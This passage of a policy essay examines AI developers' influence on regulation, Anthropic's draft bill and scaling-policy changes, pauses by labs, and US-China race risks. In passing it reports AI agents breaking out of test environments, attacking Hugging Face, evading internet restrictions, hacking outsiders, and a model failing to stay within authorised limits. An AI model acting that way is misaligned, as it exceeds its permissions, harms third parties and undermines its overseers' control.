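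Even then, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would assess the companies and could take payment from them, provided the amount didn't depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that developers would have to write safety frameworks and publish reports on new models.

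Congress already had a bipartisan bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim compared the two, as did Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*:

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Must meet standards and obtain a licence | Certify themselves |
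| Later rules | Strong powers for officials to write new rules | Almost none |
| Emergency shutdown | Stronger powers for officials | Commerce must win a court order |
| State laws | Overrides state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 | Does the same, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Evaluators' access to information | Weaker | Stronger |
| Security, escaped models and automated AI research | Weaker | Stronger |

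Most of the anger was about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law. States would lose the power to stop a dangerous model, and federal officials would have to meet a very high standard to stop one. A court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

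Bullock objected that unlicensed evaluators would compete for the companies' business by offering the least troublesome audits. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argued that the draft failed Anthropic's own test. In its June framework, the company had said that Congress should not override state law unless federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and Bores thought the draft was weaker than the framework.

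Bullock at first called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic some credit for offering more than other frontier companies had. He pointed out that someone who cared about safety might still limit the shutdown power if they didn't trust the president with it. The events of February and June had given Anthropic good reason for such distrust. Hashim and Mowshowitz drew a harsher conclusion from the same history, and thought the company had become more worried about the government using its powers against Anthropic than about the government lacking powers over everyone. Both motives could be real, and either way the company's experience as a target affected what it asked for on the public's behalf.

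In a long reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the draft put existing ideas into legal language and did not contain everything the company wanted. He explained that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any law that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level, so the company had to address concerns about preemption on all sides. He promised clearer wording so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. The damage thresholds came from California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the courts' role as a guard against abuse but accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

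Mowshowitz objected that the Hugging Face attack would not have met the thresholds, and he said a government facing an irreversible danger should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. But he welcomed a provision that let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release.

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's position was much closer to that of his critics. In passages of the November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause. He also wanted the government to be able to block releases and internal training. The critics, none of whom built frontier models, had apparently influenced the developer.

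### Cartel or rubber stamp

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. This can happen without bad faith. A frontier company depends on investors and suppliers of computing power who expect a return, and its policy staff are unlikely to spend long promoting a law that would ruin the company. They can sincerely favour regulation and still prefer the version that burdens their employer least.

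Free-market critics think Anthropic asks for too much. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would keep out newcomers, while an agreed slowdown would let established companies spend less on training without fear of being overtaken. It compares Amodei's request for a narrow exemption from competition law, so that companies can discuss safety, to the trade associations that the head of General Electric proposed during the Great Depression. It also questions the evaluators' independence. Open Philanthropy, which helps fund the evaluator METR, has a co-founder who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. In August 2026, Sacks similarly complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that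 plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

The charge that a pacing rule would create a cartel is right about the companies' incentives, but a rule that benefits incumbents isn't necessarily bad for safety. In Gan's model, the common rule that is best for the labs as a group also sharply lowers the risk of catastrophe. Economists normally object to cartels because they reduce output, but a pacing rule is meant to slow the growth of dangerous capabilities. A cartel could still raise prices and shut out rivals without slowing research, so the safety benefit depends on what the companies agree to limit.

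The companies also haven't behaved much like a cartel. When Nvidia's chief executive organised a letter against restricting open-weight models, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined. Amodei answered that he had never called for a ban and considered less capable open models "a public good". METR has ties to Anthropic but still criticised the company's August risk report.

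Safety campaigners think Anthropic asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that two researchers at the AI Futures Project expect case-by-case approval of models to fail because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. They think companies would then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

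By November, Bullock had lost patience too. He praised Amodei's new essay but said that the company had used its influence for only one federal bill, the leaked one, and that people should judge the company by its actions. He must have meant safety bills, since Amodei also backs federal bills on chip exports.

These critics' views lead to different predictions about whether Anthropic will support a strong federal bill. If the company wants strict rules that only incumbents can afford, it should support one. Bullock predicts that it will vigorously oppose one, and has invited the company to prove him wrong.

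### Amodei's list of sacrifices

Calvin broadened his criticism on 19 October. Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's nine examples of Anthropic acting like any other company in a race. They include a team to design its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automated research, and the 2026 rewrite of its safety policy.

Amodei replied two days later with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and improved safety, as Constantin reported in *I take responsibility* (2026). The first was its work on SB 53, when regulation was unpopular. Others included safeguards against biological weapons strict enough to annoy biologists, the four-month delay of Mythos, the dispute of February 2026, support for export controls, and a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. In a June essay, he had called for the government to have the power to block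 model releases, which he said brought intense attacks. Mowshowitz agreed that the nine decisions were costly, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

The list is evidence against the accusation that Anthropic never gives anything up. It is weaker evidence of political influence, because a company can make sacrifices for a position without changing anything. Most of the items concern how Anthropic runs its own business. Among the political items, SB 53 became law in a weaker form than Anthropic wanted, and Congress had not created the blocking power by the end of November.

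Amodei also conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's examples better, all of which concerned its dealings with government or its reaction to them. They were the draft bill, a comment after the Accord that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than of misaligned goals, but it later withdrew from that position. This episode is a serious problem if officials listen to developers because developers have the information, since Anthropic had both the facts and an interest in the most reassuring account of them.

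Nate Soares, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, makes a moral argument that doesn't depend on whether the sacrifices were large. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require building it. He complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he really believed AI could kill everyone, Amodei changed the subject. A single interview can't show that gaining influence has made Amodei less frank, but that influence is supposed to make this kind of frankness valuable.

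### Influence without a model

In July 2023, days after the White House announced its commitments, Amodei asked a Senate subcommittee for testing and auditing of AI models. The subcommittee also heard from two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who didn't need a frontier model to be invited. Bengio went on to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, which about thirty governments supported after the Bletchley summit. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and the press and politicians paid more attention to him afterwards. Bengio and Hinton had unusual scientific reputations, so their success doesn't mean that any worried researcher could have the same influence.

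Campaign groups have been at least as important in legislation. Encode co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, so organisations that don't build models helped start the bills that Anthropic later amended or endorsed. Outsiders also often fail. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Bengio and others signed it, but no leading company paused. Hinton and Bengio both supported SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it.

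Government institutes have made governments less dependent on developers for information. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and hired technical staff who test frontier models themselves, often before release. These institutes still rely mostly on companies' cooperation, so they need frontier developers who are willing to give them access. This supports making access compulsory more than it supports adding another developer.

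By late 2026 the politics of AI had changed, for reasons that had little to do with any developer's place in policy discussions. Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections for its AI campaign, and eight states asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy whom Stanton interviewed, thought voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI".

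### Telling the causes apart

Amodei says that when he called in June for the government to be able to block model releases, the idea was at or beyond the edge of what politicians would discuss. By October it was in the middle of the debate. Anthropic's argument and its place at the frontier had hardly changed in those four months, but agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked real organisations. These incidents explain the change better than Anthropic's place at the frontier does, though Amodei may have helped by having a proposal ready when they happened.

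Good evidence that being a developer gives a company more influence would be officials' records of why they changed a text, or a case in which they rejected a proposal from campaigners and accepted the same proposal from a developer. The revisions to SB 1047 come closest, and they made the bill weaker. Influence also has to be large to justify joining the race. In Gan's example, a third lab needed about a one-in-three chance of producing a binding common rule to offset the risk it added. Nothing that Congress, California or the White House had adopted by November 2026 limited the pace of AI development.

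The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a better test, because Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act differ in ways that should be visible in any final law. If Congress adopts the draft's provisions on escaped models and automated AI research, which Hashim considered improvements on FRONTIER, Anthropic can reasonably claim to have made the law safer. If Congress adopts the draft's demanding court procedure, the company will have shown that it has influence and used it to make dangerous models harder to stop. A strong law with licensed evaluators and no broad preemption would owe more to campaigners and voters, unless Anthropic lobbied hard for it. There may also be no law at all. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever Congress passes.

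## Holding a lead and giving it up for safety

No law yet limits the pace of AI development, so a developer that wants more time for safety research has to create that time itself. One plan is to get ahead of competitors, stop before building a model that would be too dangerous, and do safety research until rivals have almost caught up. People who debate the plan call it "burning the lead". It gives a developer a reason to want to be first that doesn't depend on influencing anyone else.

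In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes a version for a world that has failed to agree on a global pause. (SURA, the position he opposes, is short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness".) The leading companies that worry about alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) pause together. They can stop for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't share the worry. They save the pause until AI is nearly superintelligent, because such AI could do much of the alignment research they pause for. Just before the others would overtake them, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that world.

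The plan fails if the lead is too short, if the companies don't notice that it's time to stop, or if they notice and carry on anyway. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, similarly separates safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. It argues that restraint matters because safety progress takes time at every stage of development.

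Noticing the right moment may be very hard. Amodei has promised to stop if safe AI proves impossible, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how he would discover this. Anthropic has also warned that the worst case may at first look like the best. A company that wants to wait until the last moment must also know how advanced its rivals are. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models for about two months before it announced them in April 2026, so anyone who judged the company by its public models during that time would have underestimated its progress.

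A company's willingness to stop is hard to test in advance. Under the plan, it would have to stop when its AI is worth the most and a competitor may be only weeks behind.

### How long the leads are

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no rival clearly matched it until Claude 3 Opus a year later. Leads are now much shorter. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

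Even the ranking of the leading developers depends on the measure and the week. Artificial Analysis' November scores put Anthropic's best public model well ahead of OpenAI's. On 26 November, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave both companies a model score of 174 on a different scale. OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra 6.2, by then, which may explain some of the difference. Neither comparison covers unreleased models, which matter most for this plan.

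In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead that it could give up for safety. This forecast is about the final stage of the race, so today's scores can't confirm it. But there is good reason to expect leads to shrink as rivals speed up, because the time a rival needs to catch up is the gap in capability divided by the rival's speed. A rival that is three months behind at its present pace would be only six weeks behind if it doubled that pace, as OpenAI might by automating its research.

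A month is less time than Anthropic has allowed for recent safety work. It held back its Mythos-class models for about four months while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, and it recently allowed at least six weeks to improve security and alignment before its next big training run. Both jobs are probably easier than aligning a superintelligence. Supporters can answer that AI would do the work much faster. If it made researchers twelve times as productive, as Anthropic's employees estimated for themselves, they could do a year's work in a month. But METR gave that estimate very little weight, and the researchers would be relying on AI whose alignment they had not yet established.

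A careful company could gain more time by persuading its closest rivals to join Alexander's joint pause than by getting a few weeks further ahead of them. If Anthropic and OpenAI are level, they may still share a lead over everyone else. They would need Google to join too, since its best model scored higher than GPT-6 Astra in November. If all the American frontier companies took part, their lead would be over Chinese developers, and Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months.

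### The case for Anthropic's plan, and the case against

CA23 describes a "revealed strategy" that Anthropic's behaviour implies. In this account, the company races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pauses to use up its lead on alignment research, and then completes the intelligence explosion, the process in which AI rapidly improves AI. Finally, it gambles on a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Amodei says that the race to the top does not mean rushing to finish first, and his essay does not include a pivotal act. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz responds to other critics who accuse Anthropic of planning to hand power to AI by saying that it has no plan.

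Although CA23 calls the strategy "deeply flawed", the essay first offers six points in its favour:

- Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and few other people have laid out a full plan for it.
- If the risk of misaligned AI is negligible, Anthropic's strategy might be the best one.
- People today are not especially moral, which could justify Anthropic in seeking power.
- Anthropic's models misbehave less in ordinary ways than OpenAI's.
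- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The last two points are the familiar claims about the influence a developer gains by taking part in the race, and they would hold even if Anthropic never gave up a lead for safety. Good everyday behaviour is welcome, but it is weak evidence of how a much more capable system that can recognise tests would behave. The second point doesn't support the pause, because a company facing a negligible risk of misalignment would have little reason to stop for alignment research.

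The third point could make the race more dangerous. If rivals believe that Anthropic means to use its lead to gain power over everyone, they have reason to fear even a safe victory by Anthropic. In the formal models, this is high enmity.

CA23's main practical objection is that the lead will be too short. This is a serious problem for a company that relies on its own lead, because it will have helped speed up the race to gain time that it then doesn't get. Some critics add that the risk would be very high even if Anthropic had a small lead to give up.

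### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise to pause, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, did not depend on having a lead. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

The October 2024 version had a wider exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements "because the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the total risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the American government to regulate. The exception did not apply if Anthropic reached the threshold first, so it would still have to stop if its safeguards were inadequate.

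Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that obligation. Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first unless other developers have explicitly committed to hold back, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The new policy relies on "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead. As written, that is close to the plan of burning a lead, but Anthropic judges whether its lead is significant, and if leads last only weeks, it may never have to pause.

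Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with Time. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes him as saying that commitments by one company made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company pausing does not make the world safer if the others keep moving fast. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original promise, also advocated the change. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

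Anthropic's own review found that the old policy had led to stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. It also found that the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous any particular model was, and that governments had acted slowly. Defenders of the change argue that Anthropic went first so that others would follow. Sixteen companies made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024, so the defenders overstate their case when they add that nobody followed. But no leading company has shown that it would keep such a promise while its rivals continued.

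Tech Trenches, a technology blog, accepts Kaplan's logic and finds it alarming for that reason. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the promise and at $380 billion when it withdrew it. The blog argues that Anthropic dropped the industry's strongest safety commitment once it put the company at a disadvantage, but does not claim that the money caused the change. A promise that lapses whenever rivals advance can't slow a close race, because some rival is nearly always advancing.

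The old promise still had some value because it gave Anthropic a reason to finish its safeguards before its models needed them, and the company did put one demanding set in place. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. He thinks people relied on the promise and that withdrawing it will make later agreements harder to trust, though he credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly. Habryka thinks the old policy was so unworkable that Anthropic should never have published it. He supports the decision to abandon it, but also thinks people are right to hold the company accountable.

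In June 2026, Anthropic returned to the idea of a pause, saying "it would be good for the world to have the option" of slowing or temporarily stopping frontier development, as quoted in Scientific American. Its support for a pause depended on what rivals did. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the statement rhetoric that required no sacrifice, about an option the company would probably never take.

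### What the companies gave up in 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI did hold back work in 2026, however:

| Decision | Length | Likely cost | Outside check | Did an incident force it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Mythos-class models from general release | February to June | Sales, and part of a lead of several months | Release date is public; starting date comes from Anthropic | No; the models' skill at cyberattacks did |
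| OpenAI pauses training in August | Two weeks for some training; its largest planned run waits until 28 August | Not published | Outsiders studied the attack, but the pause rests on OpenAI's word | Yes, the attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI pauses other work on its most capable models in September | No end date in its announcement | Not published | OpenAI's word | Yes, an agent evaded internet restrictions |
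| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A newer Astra came out within about eight weeks | A planned October release | OpenAI's internal tests | No public incident; the model failed tests |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | Up to six weeks of progress | A stock market filing mentions the delay | No, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic waits before using new models in capabilities research | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Probably a few days at most | None announced | No |

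In his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. The company gave the models only to selected partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. Sceptics said the warnings about Mythos were marketing. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is somewhat sympathetic to this view, because Anthropic released a version with added safeguards two months after announcing that the original was too dangerous for the public.

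Four months is a long time to withhold a valuable product, and the sceptics' explanation doesn't account well for the sales Anthropic gave up. The delay did not put investors off, though. Before the general release, Anthropic raised $65 billion at more than twice its February valuation. The delay also gave people defending computer systems more time. But a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one, so the delay did not pause the race towards more powerful AI.

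Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August pauses followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

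These decisions show that a company under heavy commercial pressure will stop some work after something goes wrong. Giving up a lead for safety requires the company to stop earlier, while its models still seem to be under control. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to this, because OpenAI acted on test results before releasing the model.

Anthropic's delayed pretraining is better evidence that a developer will hold back without an emergency. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities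 to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the loss could be large. It would be smaller if Anthropic's rivals slowed down too. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks OpenAI lost about as much time to its safety problems this autumn. Another asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway.

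Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original schedule. But Anthropic had already told prospective investors about a delay of "more than a month" in the document it filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. A false statement there could have led to lawsuits, so the delay was probably real. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to check whether the schedule changed and whether pretraining waits until January.

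The 14-day rule sets developers back much less. Suppose that each new model lets researchers work 10% faster than the previous one. Using the old model for 14 more days then loses them a little over one day of progress. Even if the new model doubled their speed, they would lose only a week. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would lose them five to eight days of progress with the 10% speedup and 30 to 45 with the doubling. Lotz reports that Amodei regards the voluntary rule as a small first step towards such a speed limit.

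The rule is hard to enforce because Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety research. Better training methods can make a model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides which purpose a project serves. Tech Trenches also notes that the company has not promised to publish a record of which projects used a new model during the 14 days.

### Who could make a company stop

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion. In its filing, the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. That warning gives it some protection if shareholders later complain about a delay. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors are allowed to weigh its public mission against profit, but neither the warning nor this legal status requires them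 to choose a pause.

Investors didn't seem to mind the six-week delay. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the news spread, although index funds also had to buy them that day. A longer pause would be harder to afford. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion, about eleven times its annual revenue at the current rate, and OpenAI's ratio is similar. The companies need to grow quickly to pay these bills, and much of that growth has to come from more capable models. In 2026 both kept selling the models they had already released, but a company giving up its lead for safety might have to withhold its best product for months.

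Anthropic's main internal safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the directors. The trustees can therefore appoint people who would support a pause, but they have no direct control over training. Anthropic also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trustees could lose those powers in a dispute with shareholders.

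OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed that formal authority may not be enough to enforce a board's decision. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control of the company and no duty to make money for investors. It dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. The dispute also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

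The directors explained themselves poorly, and they were not trying to halt a dangerous training run, so a board with a clear warning from its own safety researchers might win more support. But employees were able to defeat the board because they could continue their work at a competitor. Anthropic's trustees would face the same threat if they tried to impose a pause that most staff opposed.

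## The argument applied to the United States and China

If every American company agreed to pause, Chinese companies could still carry on. People who want America to stay ahead therefore apply the argument for joining the race to the whole country. They argue that some state will build powerful AI soon whatever the United States does, and that its danger depends on who builds it. In their view, a democracy in the lead can take precautions and set terms for other countries, and these gains outweigh the harm of racing.

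### Build first, then bargain

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a full version of this argument in June 2024. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he proposed that the United States compete fiercely to get "a healthy lead" and use part of it to work on alignment when AI began rapidly improving AI. From that position of strength, Washington would oversee an international safety regime. His proposal applies the plan of burning the lead to a country instead of a company.

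Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead, but to slow down at the same time. In the last step of his September plan, the United States would coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", as he put it in November. These controls restrict sales of advanced chips. In the summer, he told critics that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments. Axios reports that he asked for tighter chip controls instead.

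The American government has talked more about winning than about what it would do with a lead. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Trump has since written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration says it seeks "global AI dominance". He also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's term for AI). Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned. That weakens the argument at premise 3, because a lead reduces risk only if the government holding it wants to use it for safety.

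### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Amodei's figure of six to twelve months is similar. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came closer last summer, scoring 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, three points behind Anthropic's Fable and one ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz, in *AI #177 Part 2*, presumed that the score overstated the model's abilities. Artificial Analysis has revised the index since then, so the score can't be compared with the November scores.

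These estimates leave out unreleased models, but they suggest that Chinese developers could probably match today's American models within about a year. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if the Americans slowed down, because catching up with another developer is easier than advancing without one to follow. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", in which they train cheaper models on Claude's answers. Critics reply that distillation is a standard part of AI development. If the accusation is right, each new Claude model also helps Anthropic's Chinese rivals advance.

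How long the United States could pause before Chinese developers caught up depends on how far behind they are and how fast they would advance during the pause. If they were seven months behind and kept their present pace, they would catch up in seven months. If they advanced at only half that pace without new American models to learn from, they would need fourteen. The Chinese government might also spend more if it saw a chance to overtake, which would shorten either period.

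Export controls are meant to maintain the gap between the two countries, but there are ways around them. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions claims of black-market sales, Chinese companies renting chips abroad, and advanced Nvidia chips found in a data centre that China Telecom used. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against some of these workarounds. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), foreign data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sold there might end up in China.

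Chinese companies would hardly go to this trouble if they had enough good chips at home, so the controls probably do slow them down. It is much harder to say by how many months, because money, talent and access to American models also affect the gap. The American government has been inconsistent. It allows some sales to China under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors. In November Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips", but also that if America didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which no export control would prevent.

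### What China's government appears to want

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. In a speech in Shanghai last summer, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Xi Jinping talked about using AI to upgrade traditional industries, encouraging open-source models, and keeping AI "always under human control". China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 likewise concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and aims for more than 90% uptake of some applications by 2030.

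Speeches are weak evidence of secret intentions, and Mowshowitz points out that a country that is behind has an interest in asking everyone to share. China's armed forces also have reasons to want better AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that they have sought to use it to make decisions faster than their adversaries. Even if China's government cares mostly about using AI in factories and hospitals, Chinese companies like Moonshot can still get close to the frontier.

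There is therefore stronger evidence that Chinese companies will build very capable AI than that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence first. This difference matters for American policy because a government that isn't racing might start if it thinks the United States is.

### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI as a race does harm even if nobody is racing. It makes careful work look like a luxury and other countries look like threats, which leaves less room to discuss cooperation. It can also persuade the other side to race. If a race does begin, developers may cut corners, and if somebody wins, too few people may hold too much power.

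Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote that the story of a China locked in a race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. In the late 1950s, for example, American advocates of more missiles exaggerated the supposed "missile gap". Anthropic also benefits when fear of China defeats proposals for a pause, although it loses revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

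It is hard to tell how much of the competition comes from talk, since people also talk more about a rival when it gets stronger. The clearest case of China speeding up came after ChatGPT, when Chinese investors responded to a product that worked. American companies could probably provoke the same reaction without mentioning China.

### Three risks of racing

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and they think cooperation could secure most of the expected benefits of racing at much lower risk. In their October 2026 paper with Rendall, they name losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI as three dangers of racing.

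At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. Spies might also steal whatever gives the winner its advantage. An advocate of racing can reply that a country that holds back is even more likely to lose. This is true if China will go at full speed regardless. If China is still undecided, an American sprint could push it to race too, and China's faster progress would then reduce the lead the United States had gained.

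The danger of war comes largely from uncertainty. Nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger, and both may expect to win a war. Faster military AI leaves less time to think in a crisis. A government might also attack because it fears that its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage, for example by finding all of that government's nuclear submarines. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, over which the two countries might fight even without an AI race.

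The political scientist James Fearon disputes the worst of this, because he thinks nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Another political scientist, Sarah Kreps, has argued that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues also concede that it is hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they reply to Fearon that mistaken fears can still make a government quick to attack. Fearon's argument also weakens the case for racing. If a superintelligence couldn't disarm China, getting it first would be worth much less, and so would the bargaining power Aschenbrenner hoped to use.

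Loss of control differs from the other two dangers because both countries would suffer from it whoever was ahead. A race leaves less time for alignment research and makes it harder for the two countries to collaborate on it. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials with a similar attitude would accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind.

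In the Oxford model, the precautions a leader can take and still win depend on how much its rival minds losing. If American leaders promise dominance, China has more reason to fear even a safe American victory. With an American lead of 0.4, if China's enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the highest safety level at which the United States still wins falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

Aschenbrenner's healthy lead is the best answer to the danger of losing control, since it could give developers time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that China might not wait while the United States built superintelligence, and that an American monopoly on it could help a dictator at home. In practice, a company also can't use the national lead on its own, because American companies are much closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. If Anthropic stops for half a year, OpenAI or Google will probably pass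 it long before a Chinese company does.

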